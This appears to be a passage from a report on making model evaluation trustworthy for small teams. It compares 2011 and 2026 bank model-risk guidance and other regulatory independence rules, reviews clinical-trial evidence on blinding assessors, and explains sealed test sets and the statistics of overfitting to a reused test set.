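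Supervisors accepted an exception to this default in 2011, saying that builders and users may do some validation work most effectively, as long as an independent party reviews that work critically and carries out additional checks. This suits a small team well. The clinic's engineer could run the test and write it up, and a reviewer from outside the project could then recompute the score from the raw answers, search for patients who appear in both the training and test data, and read every message that the engineer excluded. The reviewer would need access to all of the engineer's work but would not have to repeat weeks of it.

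Standing is harder to write into a job description. In the FDIC text, standing includes explicit authority to challenge the builders and escalate findings, and a boss with enough influence to make sure someone deals with them. Staff who control model risk should be able to restrict a model's use. If validators find serious defects, the bank should not use the model until it has resolved them, or should use it only under very tight limits. The FDIC also suggests judging influence by whether the bank has changed its models, or how it uses them, because of what validators found.

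### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict | Experts with enough independence to stay objective |
| Separate reporting lines | One way to support independence | No expectation, though clashing incentives between builders and validators count as a possible conflict of interest |
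| Periodic review | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use call for |
| Banks concerned | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models; in the FDIC's version, generally from $1 billion in assets | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

A week after the change, the law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It concluded that the agencies have "de-emphasized" the independence of validation, citing the removal of detailed passages on reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers.

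Orrick's summary is right about the detail, but the principle changed less than it suggests. The 2011 guidance already said that "independence is not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. The later guidance says that the quality of validation "depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". Under both versions, a supervisor should look at what the review achieved. However, the default expectation that a reviewer has no stake in the verdict has weakened, so a bank that lets builders validate their own models now has less to explain than before.

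The new guidance also has less force. The agencies call it non-enforceable and state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The old text was also guidance, but American Banker notes that the GAO had found that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. Orrick reports that banks spent heavily on complying with it. Supervisors can still act against a bank whose poor management of models breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The agencies have been redefining that category too, and the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule on such practices in August 2026.

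A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI from the guidance, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Oddly, the guidance could therefore apply if a bank sorted customer messages with the kind of simple statistical classifier that Basu and colleagues tested on patient messages, but not if it used a large language model for the same job.

When the agencies issued the guidance, they promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the request for information would come "in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

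The OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems (it uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence"). The framework bases controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank may need more independent validation when the stakes are higher. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework therefore gives examiners a reason to ask who validated a bank's language model without giving them a new standard to enforce.

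### Does the reviewer need a separate boss?

These changes reflect an old disagreement about whether a reviewer must answer to someone other than the builder's manager, or whether a good review is enough.

One argument for giving reviewers a separate reporting line is that sharing a manager with the builders puts indirect pressure on them. A manager seldom orders a reviewer to pass a bad model, but the reviewer sits in the same meetings about the launch date, knows whose bonus depends on it, and will need the builders' goodwill next month. Even a careful reviewer can then settle each doubtful case in the model's favour. With a separate line, the reviewer no longer reports to a manager who gains when the model passes.

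A separate reporting line is also easy to verify. An examiner can confirm it in minutes, but has to understand the model to judge how rigorous the review was. The separate line also stays in place when staff change. If a bank's only safeguard is one stubborn validator, it loses that safeguard when the validator resigns.

A 2026 proposal would apply this reasoning to organisations that deploy AI by having each set up an evaluation unit with its own reporting line. That takes at least three people: a builder, an evaluator, and someone above both who did not build the model. Many small teams have nobody for the third role because the founder helped build the model.

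People who would judge only the review itself, not the reviewer's independence, can argue that formal independence often achieves nothing. According to American Banker, Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had an internal audit department before both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. The article uses these cases to call for stronger governance of AI, but they are also evidence that a separate committee is not enough.

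More independent reviewers also tend to know less about the model. In a small bank, perhaps two people understand the credit model, and one of them built it. A reviewer from another department would be more independent but might find much less. In the terms used earlier, r rises while f falls, so their product can rise or fall.

Independent review also costs money. The OCC acknowledged in *Model Risk Management* (2025), a clarification for smaller banks, that even small, uncomplicated banks had run full validations every year or set up in-house modelling teams, whether or not their risks justified it. Some of that money might have paid for better reviews of the few models that mattered.

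Neither side has much evidence. The agencies based both versions of the guidance on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and neither version reports whether validators with a separate manager find more faults or get more of them fixed. The industry feedback also deserves some caution because banks pay for validation and want to spend less on it.

The choice matters most when nobody competent will read the review. A large bank's examiners can read it, so for them the reporting line is one clue among several. Nobody will examine the clinic's team of three, and a hospital considering their sorter sees only the words "independently reviewed". If the team cannot offer a separate reporting line, it can at least give the hospital a record of the review. That record could cover the FDIC's signs of a good process: clear documentation, the issues that objective people raised, and what management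 did about them. A record of a delayed launch or a withdrawn claim is harder to fake than a list of faults, which the team could pad with trivial ones.

### How few people the rules accept

A large bank that follows the 2011 guidance in full has builders who make the model, validators who challenge it, and internal auditors who check that the validators do their job. An auditor who helps with validation may not then assess the whole arrangement. A bank may hire outsiders for any of this work, but the FDIC still wants someone at the bank who can understand the results and follow up on them.

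The OCC has loosened the validation schedule for smaller banks. Its 2025 clarification does not require annual validation, and the OCC promises not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how broadly it validates, as long as the bank reasonably matched the work to its risks. The clarification sets no minimum number of people and does not address whether a builder may also be the validator. It is also a weak precedent for very small teams, because the OCC counts any bank with up to $30 billion in assets as a community bank, and such a bank may have hundreds of employees to choose a reviewer from.

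NIST comes closer to specifying how many reviewers are needed. In Measure 1.3 of its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), it recommends that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. One suitable colleague would satisfy the first option. However, the term "front-line developer" may not exclude everyone who helped build the model. The clinic's nurse wrote no code and so might qualify as a reviewer, but is still a builder and would be reviewing a model that learned the nurse's own judgements. NIST also recommends consulting users, domain experts, people outside the team and affected communities as necessary, which could bring in someone who disagrees with the nurse.

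Medical-device makers long had a stricter rule that a small company could still meet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required each formal design review to include at least one person without direct responsibility for the design stage under review. Because the rule applied stage by stage, someone who built one stage could be the independent reviewer of another. The clinic's engineer could have reviewed the labelling guide, and the nurse could have reviewed the training. Two people could therefore meet the independence requirement, though each review also had to include representatives of every function concerned and any specialists it needed.

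That rule lapsed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA replaced its own design rules with an international standard, ISO 13485. The standard requires design reviews to include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but it does not separately require someone without direct responsibility for the work under review. It still forbids internal auditors to audit their own work, but those audits check the company's procedures rather than the quality of the design. A small manufacturer that drops its independent reviewer saves some hours but may lose its only scheduled opportunity for an outsider to challenge the design.

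Laboratories that test the safety of chemicals and medicines follow the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. Each laboratory needs a quality assurance programme, run by people who report directly to management and take no part in the studies they check. Because a small laboratory may be unable to employ someone solely for this work, the 1999 revision of *Quality Assurance and GLP* allowed a part-time appointment, as long as at least one person held the responsibility permanently. It also allowed staff who run studies in one department to check studies in another, and laboratories to bring in people from outside.

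This is probably the most useful model for a small AI team, because it keeps the separation without requiring a full-time post. But quality assurance staff mainly check whether a study followed its plan and whether the report matches the raw data. They don't have to judge whether the plan was good. A part-time checker like this could catch the clinic's engineer excluding messages after seeing the score, but could easily miss that the test contained no messages from parents.

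All of these rules make some allowance for small organisations, but those that specify a reviewer's independence still require a second person. None counts a lone builder's self-review as independent.

### Four difficult reviewers

Small teams rarely find a reviewer who clearly meets all three conditions. More often they have to choose among people who each fail one.

Suppose the clinic's engineer hires a junior analyst to review the model. The analyst may be skilled, but the engineer sets the analyst's pay and decides what happens to the findings, so both reporting a problem and acting on it depend on the person with the most to lose. The 2011 text leaves some room for this arrangement because supervisors were to judge independence by outcomes. An analyst who had already stopped two releases would be a good sign, but a new analyst has no such history. The simplest fix is to send the analyst's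 written findings to the clinic's medical director at the same time as to the engineer, so that the engineer can dispute them but not hide them.

A colleague with shares in the company has a less obvious problem, because a shareholder also loses money if the model fails. Suppose the colleague owns 2% of a company worth $5 million, so the shares are worth $100,000. Suppose a successful launch would double their value to $200,000, and a serious failure, with probability p, would make them worthless. If the model launches, the shares are worth (1 − p) × $200,000 on average, which is more than $100,000 whenever p is below 50%. The colleague therefore has a financial reason to approve a model with a 40% chance of serious failure, which no clinic would accept. Reputation and conscience push the other way, and most people would not do this calculation. Even so, the shares reward the colleague for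 being more willing to take risks than patients are. Under the 2011 default, this colleague has a stake in the verdict and should not be the only validator.

A former builder who moved to another project six months ago has more expertise than anyone else available, and knows which part of the data came in late and which shortcut the team meant to fix. But reviewing conceptual soundness would require them to criticise their own choices. The old FDA rule suggests a sensible division, where the former builder reviews only the stages that others have built since. Someone else should review the rest, and should interview the former builder early, before deciding what to test. The FDIC considers developers an important source of information, but says a validator should not depend on them as the sole or objective source.

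The last case is a reviewer who is competent and independent of the project but whom nobody has to heed. Even if the report is excellent, the team may not read it until after the launch. A small organisation can give the reviewer standing with a short written rule that the model does not go live until the reviewer signs off or a named person overrules the reviewer in writing, with reasons. The founder keeps the final decision, which is realistic in a company of five, but has to make it openly. If the founder overrules the reviewer four times in a row, the record is also good evidence that the reviews are not effective challenge.

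Formal authority may still be of little use to a reviewer who fears dismissal. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

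The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

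It is unclear from these public statements which account is right. A company that lets outside evaluators in needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and breaking those rules can be a fair reason for dismissal. But colleagues who were not part of the investigation can't check its findings. They know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, at least one of them after a dispute over contact with an evaluator. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, some colleagues may become more careful about what they report.

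This kind of dispute would be less likely if the company and the reviewer agreed in writing, before testing started, on what the reviewer may share, with whom and through which channel. The agreement would protect both the reviewer and the company's secrets. A very small company needs one at least as much as OpenAI does, because the person who built the model there can often fire the reviewer.

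## Blinding the evaluator

A reviewer whose pay depends on the builder may still judge fairly if they cannot tell which answers came from the builder's model. This is called blinding, and it does not require a separate reporting line. Medical researchers have treated blinding as a basic principle since around 1950, so the best evidence on how much it helps comes from clinical trials, and that evidence is mixed.

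### Whom a trial can blind

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, often a placebo. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven groups whom researchers might blind, from pharmacists to the writers of the final paper. Four of these groups have close counterparts in a model test.

| Who knows the treatment | What that knowledge can change | Counterpart in a model test |
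|---|---|---|
| Patient | Expectations, use of other treatments, reports of symptoms | A user who rates the tool knowing it is the new version |
| Clinician | Extra attention or extra treatment for one group | An engineer who tunes one model's prompts harder than the other's |
| Outcome assessor | How doubtful results go into the record | Whoever grades the answers |
| Analyst | Which cases to exclude and which calculation to report | Whoever computes the score |

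*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) uses a scheme in which blinding patients and clinicians protects the treatment, because otherwise one group may get different care. Blinding assessors and analysts protects the measurement of the result. Patients who report their own pain are also assessors, so blinding them protects both the treatment and the measurement.

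The term "double-blind" does not specify who knew what. Monaghan and colleagues cite a survey in which trial authors gave it 15 different meanings, and the main reporting guideline for trials now recommends that authors drop the term and state who was unaware of what. A team that describes its model evaluation as "blinded" should do the same.

Blinding is easy to confuse with allocation concealment, which hides the next patient's assignment until enrolment. Without concealment, a doctor who believes in a new drug and sees that the next patient will get the placebo might hold back a very sick patient until a place on the drug comes up. The two groups would then differ before treatment began. Blinding keeps the assignment hidden after the patient has been given a treatment. A trial of surgery can conceal every assignment until enrolment, even though everyone in the operating theatre later knows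 who had which operation.

In most model tests, every model answers every question, so there is no allocation to conceal. Concealment matters if the clinic tests two sorters on live messages and the engineer can choose which one handles each message.

Blinding an evaluator is also different from choosing an independent one. An outsider is easier to blind, but is not blinded automatically. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 125 trials in which at least some participants or staff knew the treatments and somebody had to assess the outcome. Assessors who had no other involvement with the patients were blinded in 15 of 21 trials, compared with 6 of 25 when the assessor was a doctor or carer who also treated them.

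### Two assessors for the same patients

The most direct way to measure the effect of blinding is to have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) found 21 trials that did this and had usable results, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how well a patient could function.

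Their result is a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it did not. Suppose blinded assessors count 50 failures among 100 patients on the old treatment and 40 among 100 on the new one. The odds are 50/50, or 1, on the old treatment and 40/60, or 0.67, on the new. Dividing the new treatment's odds by the old treatment's gives an odds ratio of 0.67, and a lower odds ratio means the new treatment looks better. The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded assessors' odds ratio divided by the blinded assessors'. A value of 1 means that knowing the treatment made no difference, and a value below 1 means that it made the new treatment look better.

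Hróbjartsson and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.64. In the example, that would lower the odds ratio from 0.67 to 0.43. The unblinded assessors would get this result if they counted about 30 failures on the new treatment instead of 40, so changing about ten verdicts among 200 patients would make a modest improvement look large.

In the real trials, even fewer verdicts accounted for the bias. The researchers calculated that changing the verdicts for a median of 3% of the patients in a trial would remove it. In one well-known multiple sclerosis trial, changing the verdicts for two of 140 patients was enough. The three misses that the clinic's nurse reclassified were only 0.6% of the test set.

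Unblinded assessors were more optimistic than blinded assessors about patients on both the old and new treatments, but more so about those on the new one. They recorded 18% fewer failures in the comparison groups and 35% fewer in the groups that received the new treatment. A builder who judges both models generously can therefore still favour their own, and may sincerely believe they are being generous to the rival.

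Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so good agreement between graders does not rule out bias. Bias is also hard to find by spot checks. If a team graded 500 answers unblinded and a blinded colleague regraded 50, there would be about 11 disagreements at these rates, but correcting one or two would be enough to remove the bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against validating unblinded assessments with a small blinded sample because it has too little statistical power.

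The ratio varied widely between trials, from 0.02 to 14.4, and in 6 of the 21 the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. The 95% confidence interval for the average ran from 0.43 to 0.96, so the average exaggeration could be large or slight. Most of the trials concerned surgery or another procedure, and the two assessments sometimes differed in more than blinding, for instance when one assessor saw the wound and the other saw a photograph. The researchers warn against using the average of 0.64 to correct the results of other trials.

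### Comparing whole trials

Few trials use two sets of assessors. Most researchers instead start from meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments for the same condition. They compare blinded trials with unblinded ones within each meta-analysis, then average the difference over many meta-analyses. This brings in far more patients, but blinded trials also tend to be better run in other ways. In one large collection, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment.

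Page and colleagues pooled four such studies and found a ratio of 1.01 for unblinded assessors, or practically no difference. The pool included both subjective outcomes and objective ones such as death, where an assessor has little room for bias. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes they report a ratio of 0.64, but they took this result from the 2012 paper by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, so it adds no separate evidence.

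In *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017) found a ratio of 0.87 for trials with inadequate or unclear blinding. Their measure combined the blinding of patients, staff and assessors, so the effect of blinding assessors alone can't be separated out. They also found that the bias was not consistently larger for subjective outcomes than for deaths. Assessors rarely misjudge whether a patient has died, which suggests that differences in care, or other flaws in the unblinded trials, produced part of the bias.

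*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), the first of two more recent reviews, covers 47 studies. For yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.86 times those from blinded assessors in comparisons within trials and 0.82 times in comparisons between trials, which made the treatment look about 14% and 18% better. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the first figure and low confidence in the second, mainly because most of the studies comparing trials had not adjusted for other differences between the trials.

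In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies and looked at subjective outcomes separately. Their ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.69, an exaggeration of 31%, and they rated this finding as high-certainty. For patients who knew their treatment and reported their own outcomes, the ratio was 0.36. That is a reason to distrust ratings from users who know they are trying the improved version of a tool. The two reviews share an author and draw on many of the same studies, so they don't confirm each other as strongly as two separate experiments would.

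### The case against a large average effect

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, provides the best evidence that blinding matters less than its supporters believe. It covers 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials. The researchers determined separately whether patients, clinicians and assessors knew the treatment, whereas earlier studies had often relied on the label "double-blind". When the papers were unclear, they wrote to some of the trials' authors. They specified their main analyses in advance.

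For assessors of subjective outcomes, a comparison of 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses found a ratio of 1.01, meaning that trials with unblinded assessors reported about the same benefit, on average, as trials with blinded ones. If assessors judge doubtful cases in favour of the new treatment, the ratio should also fall as outcomes become more subjective. It rose instead, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real trend.

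Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who led the 2012 review, helped conceive MetaBLIND, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of people who wanted blinding to fail. The researchers write that they were surprised. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, another large comparison, had similar results. It compares 858 trials and gives a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors, and 1.01 when the harms were subjective. Unblinded patients and care providers were associated with different estimates of harm in that study, so its data could show an effect.

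| Source | Comparison of unblinded with blinded assessors | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Same patients, mostly subjective outcomes | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials, yes-or-no outcomes | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials, yes-or-no outcomes | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues | Subjective outcomes | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
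| Page and colleagues | Between trials, all outcomes | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials, subjective outcomes | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| *Influence of lack of blinding* | Between trials, harms of medicines | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.07 |

The MetaBLIND interval includes average exaggerations of up to 14%, so it barely conflicts with the milder figures from Pitre and colleagues, but it does conflict with an average of 0.64 or 0.69 across medicine.

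Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that unblinded trials may differ from blinded ones in ways that hide the bias. Trials that imitate everyday practice, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they take the treatment, are probably less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. If unblinded assessors made a treatment look better by a factor of 0.85 and everyday conditions made it look worse by a factor of 1.18, the two effects would cancel out (0.85 × 1.18 ≈ 1.00). However, the researchers think confounding would more often exaggerate the bias than hide it. Adjusting for other trial features, one at a time, barely changed their results.

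Some "blinded" assessors probably also knew the treatment. Monaghan and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that blinding succeeds in perhaps fewer than half of the trials that attempt it. If so, many comparisons are between unblinded assessors and partly unblinded ones, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

Selection may also matter. A meta-analysis could enter MetaBLIND only if it contained both blinded and unblinded trials. Fields where everyone considers blinding essential have no unblinded trials to compare, and researchers may skip blinding mainly where they expect it to make little difference. The studies with two sets of assessors have the opposite problem, since they are rare and may come from fields where people already suspected bias.

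The results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends heavily on who is judging. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspect that their 21 trials included some neutral assessors and some with strong hopes for the treatment. If half the trials had perfectly neutral assessors, with a ratio of 1, the ratio in the other half would have to be about 0.41 to produce an average of 0.64. But they had little direct support for this. When they scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, the scores had no significant relation to the size of the bias, though 21 trials are too few to rule one out.

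Blinding assessors seems to make little difference in many trials and a large difference in some, and nobody can yet reliably tell which are which. MetaBLIND still recommends blinding wherever it is feasible. The case is probably stronger for a small model team, because a builder grading their own model has more at stake than most hospital assessors, and hiding a model's name is far easier than making a convincing placebo. The size of the bias when builders grade their own models is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the clinical ratios.

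### Grading models without their names

Suppose the clinic's sorter also writes a sentence explaining each decision, and the team wants to know whether its adapted model writes better explanations than the original open-weight model. No program can settle that, so the nurse has to read the explanations. The nurse helped build the adapted model and hopes it does better.

The engineer runs both models on the same 240 messages and saves the explanations without reading them. A script then removes everything that could identify the source, such as file names, timestamps, running costs and sentences in which a model names itself. The script has to treat both sets of explanations identically. An engineer editing by hand might remove a clumsy phrase from one model's explanations but leave it in the other's.

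A common weakness of blinding in trials is that blinded assessors rely on summaries written by someone who knows the treatment. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) describes a blinded committee that judges side effects from such summaries. The writer can overstate or understate an event, which will bias the committee's judgment. For the same reason, the nurse should see the patient's full message and both full explanations, not the engineer's summary of them.

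For each message, the script puts the two explanations side by side and randomly chooses which goes on the left. People may slightly prefer the answer they read first. Always putting the adapted model on the left would therefore favour it, whereas random placement makes the preference help each model about equally. The script also shuffles the order of the messages. Shuffling matters even more when a grader scores answers one at a time, because a grader who becomes stricter as they tire would penalise whichever model came second.

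The nurse then marks each pair as left better, right better or no difference, and finishes all 240 before anyone opens the key that links answers to models. Opening the key after 50 pairs to check progress would show the nurse which style belongs to which model, and the other 190 verdicts would no longer be blinded. If the nurse later changes a verdict, the file should show both the original and the change.

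While the nurse is grading, the engineer can write the analysis on disguised data. For each pair, a script randomly picks which model gets credit for the nurse's verdict. The resulting file has realistic ties, gaps and unreadable answers, but any lead one model has is due to chance. The engineer can use it to test the program and decide how to count ties, what to exclude and which figure to report. Renaming the models K and M would protect less, because the engineer might recognise K from the number of messages it flagged. When the rules are final, the engineer replaces the scrambled credits with the real ones and runs the program once.

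Clinical research gives hardly any empirical support for blinding analysts. Pitre and colleagues found only one study with data on blinding statisticians, and its result was very uncertain. Wang and colleagues also call the effect uncertain. The argument for blinding analysts is logical: an engineer who can't see which exclusion rule favours the adapted model can't choose a rule for that reason.

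Suppose the nurse sees no difference in 40 pairs and prefers the adapted model in 118 of the other 200. If the models were equally good, the nurse would prefer each about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A result at least this far from 100 in either direction would occur by chance about once in 75 tests. This is reasonable evidence that the nurse prefers the adapted model's explanations, provided the nurse could not tell which model wrote each one.

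### Reviewing disputed labels

The sorter's main output is a label, and a program can compare it with the nurse's label without any human judgement, so blinding the person who runs the program achieves nothing. But a person still has to assign the labels used for comparison, and the nurse's review of the eight misses went wrong at that step.

A blinded review would mix the eight messages the model missed with the 33 urgent ones it caught and some that the nurse had originally marked as not urgent. The reviewer would see only the text, not the old label or the model's answer. The non-urgent messages are necessary because a reviewer who knew that every message had originally been marked urgent would know that any change was a downgrade.

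Suppose this review downgrades the same three misses but also five of the 33 messages the model caught. The model has then caught 28 of the 33 remaining urgent messages, a sensitivity of 84.8%, which is just below the clinic's 85% requirement. The one-sided review had given 87%. The review might also upgrade some messages. If the script had drawn 41 of the 459 non-urgent messages at random and the reviewer judged one of them urgent, about ten others in the full set might be urgent too. The team would then have to relabel the whole set before reporting any sensitivity.

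The nurse is a poor choice for this review after seeing the list of misses, because no script can remove that knowledge. A second clinician could do the review in an hour or two. If there isn't one, the nurse should review a sample of doubtful messages before the engineer runs the model.

### Working alone

A lone builder can follow nearly the same procedure. The script generates the answers, strips and shuffles them, and writes the key to a file that the builder doesn't open until grading is finished. The builder should not read any of the answers beforehand, because someone who has seen an answer under its model's name may remember which model wrote it.

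If the builder keeps the key, nobody else can verify that the builder didn't look at it. A friend or client can prevent this by holding the key until the grades arrive, which takes no technical knowledge. Otherwise, the builder can compute a cryptographic hash of the finished grades, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and email it to someone before opening the key. This proves that the grades did not change afterwards, but not that the builder was blinded when making them.

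Recent trials used other practical methods to maintain blinding. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals. Assessors were blinded in 44, but only 27 of those 44 reports explained how the researchers kept them blinded. Twelve trials tracked failures by having assessors record when they learned or guessed a patient's treatment, and in 11 a different assessor could take over after a failure. Two recorded their interviews so that a new assessor could rate a version with the revealing parts removed.

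This is easier with model outputs because the text is already saved. The nurse can tick a box whenever an explanation reveals its author, and someone else can regrade that pair. Some of the trials also kept assessors out of discussions about treatment. At the clinic, the nurse could avoid reading the engineer's progress reports until the grading is finished.

### When the grader can tell anyway

Models have recognisable styles, such as writing long answers with headings or always opening by restating the question. A builder who has read thousands of a model's answers will often recognise it within a sentence, so builders are the hardest people to blind.

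Partial blinding is still useful. Suppose the two models are equally good, so the adapted one should win half of the pairs, but the nurse picks it in 80% of the pairs where its output is recognisable. Without blinding, it would win 80% of all pairs. If the nurse recognises it in only 30% of pairs, it wins 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80%, or 59%. Blinding has removed most of the bias, but 59% of 200 pairs is 118, the same result that earlier looked like good evidence of a real difference.

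The team therefore needs to know how often the nurse recognised the model. It could ask for a guess after each pair, but trial researchers have used such guesses for years and disagree about their value. Monaghan and colleagues explain that a guess about the treatment may be a hunch about whether it worked. A nurse who recognises nothing but assumes that the better explanation came from the adapted model will guess correctly in 59% of the 200 decided pairs, because the adapted model won 59% of them. The main reporting guideline for trials no longer recommends using guesses to test blinding.

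The 40 ties are more informative, since the nurse can't base a guess on which answer was better. If the nurse guesses right in about 20 of them, the blinding probably worked. If the nurse gets 30 right, something in the style is revealing the model's identity.

Surgeons have sometimes hidden incisions from the rest of the care team under identical dressings large enough to cover every possible incision site. Similarly, a script can put both models' answers into one plain format and remove standard greetings. But Monaghan and colleagues add that a blinding technique must not interfere with judging the outcome. If the adapted model's explanations are easier for a busy nurse to use because they are short, cutting both models' explanations to the same length removes a real advantage.

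If the team can't hide the style, it can ask a question that leaves less room for preference. Kahan, Cro and colleagues describe a trial of blood transfusion policies for patients with internal bleeding. Each hospital followed one policy, so every doctor knew which it was. The researchers therefore stopped counting symptoms that called for interpretation and counted further bleeding only when an examination inside the body confirmed it. The stricter rule may have missed a few patients who were too ill for the examination. The clinic could similarly ask whether each explanation names the symptom that makes the message urgent, instead of asking which explanation is better. That question gives a biased grader less freedom, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation is clear.

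In a second trial described by Kahan, Cro and colleagues, doctors decided whether patients needed more fluid drained from around the lung. If an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space, the treating doctor could decide alone. In less clear cases, that doctor had to agree with a colleague who did not know which treatment the patient had received, and the chief investigator, also blinded, settled disagreements. A team with little access to a second clinician could copy this by having the nurse decide alone when a message mentions a symptom on a written list, such as chest pain, and send only unclear messages to someone who has not seen the model's answers.

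None of these measures affects what happened before grading began. If the original model was run with a careless prompt, a blinded nurse will still rate its answers as worse. Blinding also can't make up for kinds of message missing from the test, or for a builder who enters many versions and keeps the best score, as has happened on Chatbot Arena.

A blinded reviewer doesn't know which model is which or how the team built it, so they can grade answers but can't question decisions such as the choice of training data. One reviewer can do both jobs by grading first, handing over the grades, and only then reading the builders' notes.

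## Sealed test sets and plans fixed in advance

A small team can limit how much a builder gains by trying many versions of a model and keeping the best score, without hiring anyone. It can keep a sealed test set, which builders cannot see and can score their models on only a limited number of times. It can also write down the test plan, including the score a model needs for release, before anyone sees a result.

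### How many models a test set can check

The more models a team scores on the same items, the likelier it is that at least one score is badly wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits this risk. For one model and n randomly chosen items, the chance that the score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times that, because the chance that any of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). If the team accepts a total chance of error δ, then 2k × e^(−2ε²n) = δ, and solving for ε gives:

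ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of the true accuracies. The table shows this limit for δ = 0.05.

| Models chosen beforehand | Accuracy on 500 messages | Sensitivity on 41 urgent messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | within 6.1 points | within 21 points |
| 20 | within 8.2 points | within 29 points |
| 1,000 | within 10.3 points | within 36 points |

The limit grows slowly with the number of models, and it is conservative because it must hold for any true accuracy. For a single model with a true accuracy of 80%, the ordinary 95% margin is about 3.5 points. The clinic's main problem is that it has too few urgent messages to tell whether even one model meets the 85% sensitivity requirement.

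### Choosing the next model after seeing a score

The calculation assumes that all k models were chosen without any information from the test set, as Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions. An engineer who changes the prompt after seeing a model's test score and then tests again breaks this assumption. The bound then has to cover every model the engineer might have tested, including those they would have tested if the scores had been different.

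Suppose the engineer always reacts to the same feedback in the same way. If the engineer learns only whether each model beat the best so far, there are two possible second models, four possible third models, and about a million possible models in total over 20 tests. An exact score on 500 messages can take 501 values, so reporting exact scores allows far more possible models.

| What the engineer learns after each of 20 tests | Models the bound must cover | Limit on the error |
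|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 8.2 points |
| Whether the model beat the best so far | about 1 million | 13.2 points |
| The exact score | about 10⁵¹ | 35 points |

Most engineers' errors will be far smaller than these worst cases, but it takes little skill to produce a large one. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which someone submits programs that answer at random, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 400 random programs and the clinic's 500 messages, the combination would score about 69% on the test but 50% on new messages, an error of about 19 points. If someone had fixed all 401 programs before seeing any scores, the limit would have been 9.8 points.

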